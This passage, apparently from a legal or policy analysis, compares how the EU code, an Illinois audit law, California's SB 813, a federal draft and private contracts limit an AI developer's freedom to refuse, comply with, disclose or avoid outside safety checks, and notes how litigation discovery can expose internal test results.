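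| Is the developer free… | EU code | Illinois audit | California's SB 813 | Federal draft | Purchase or insurance contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to adopt it? | Yes, but it must show compliance another way | No | Yes | No | Yes, if it gives up the sale or cover |
| Not to comply? | Not with the Act's duties | No | Yes | No | No, once it signs |
| Not to disclose? | Partly, since much goes only to the AI Office | No, apart from redactions | Yes | It must tell officials, but audit reports stay confidential | Depends on the contract |
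| To refuse outside checks? | Usually not, if it signs | No, from 2028 | Yes | No | Depends on the contract |

Illinois removes all four freedoms but lets the developer choose much of what it is checked against. The federal draft limits that choice more but lets the developer keep the results from the public. SB 813 removes none of the freedoms, though it could make voluntary checks more credible by setting criteria for the people who do them.

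Negligence law lets a developer refuse every voluntary check, but it can force the developer to disclose the results of checks it does undergo. In a lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents, including test results the developer never meant to publish. A developer that expects this may test more carefully, or it may avoid tests whose results it would not want to hand over.
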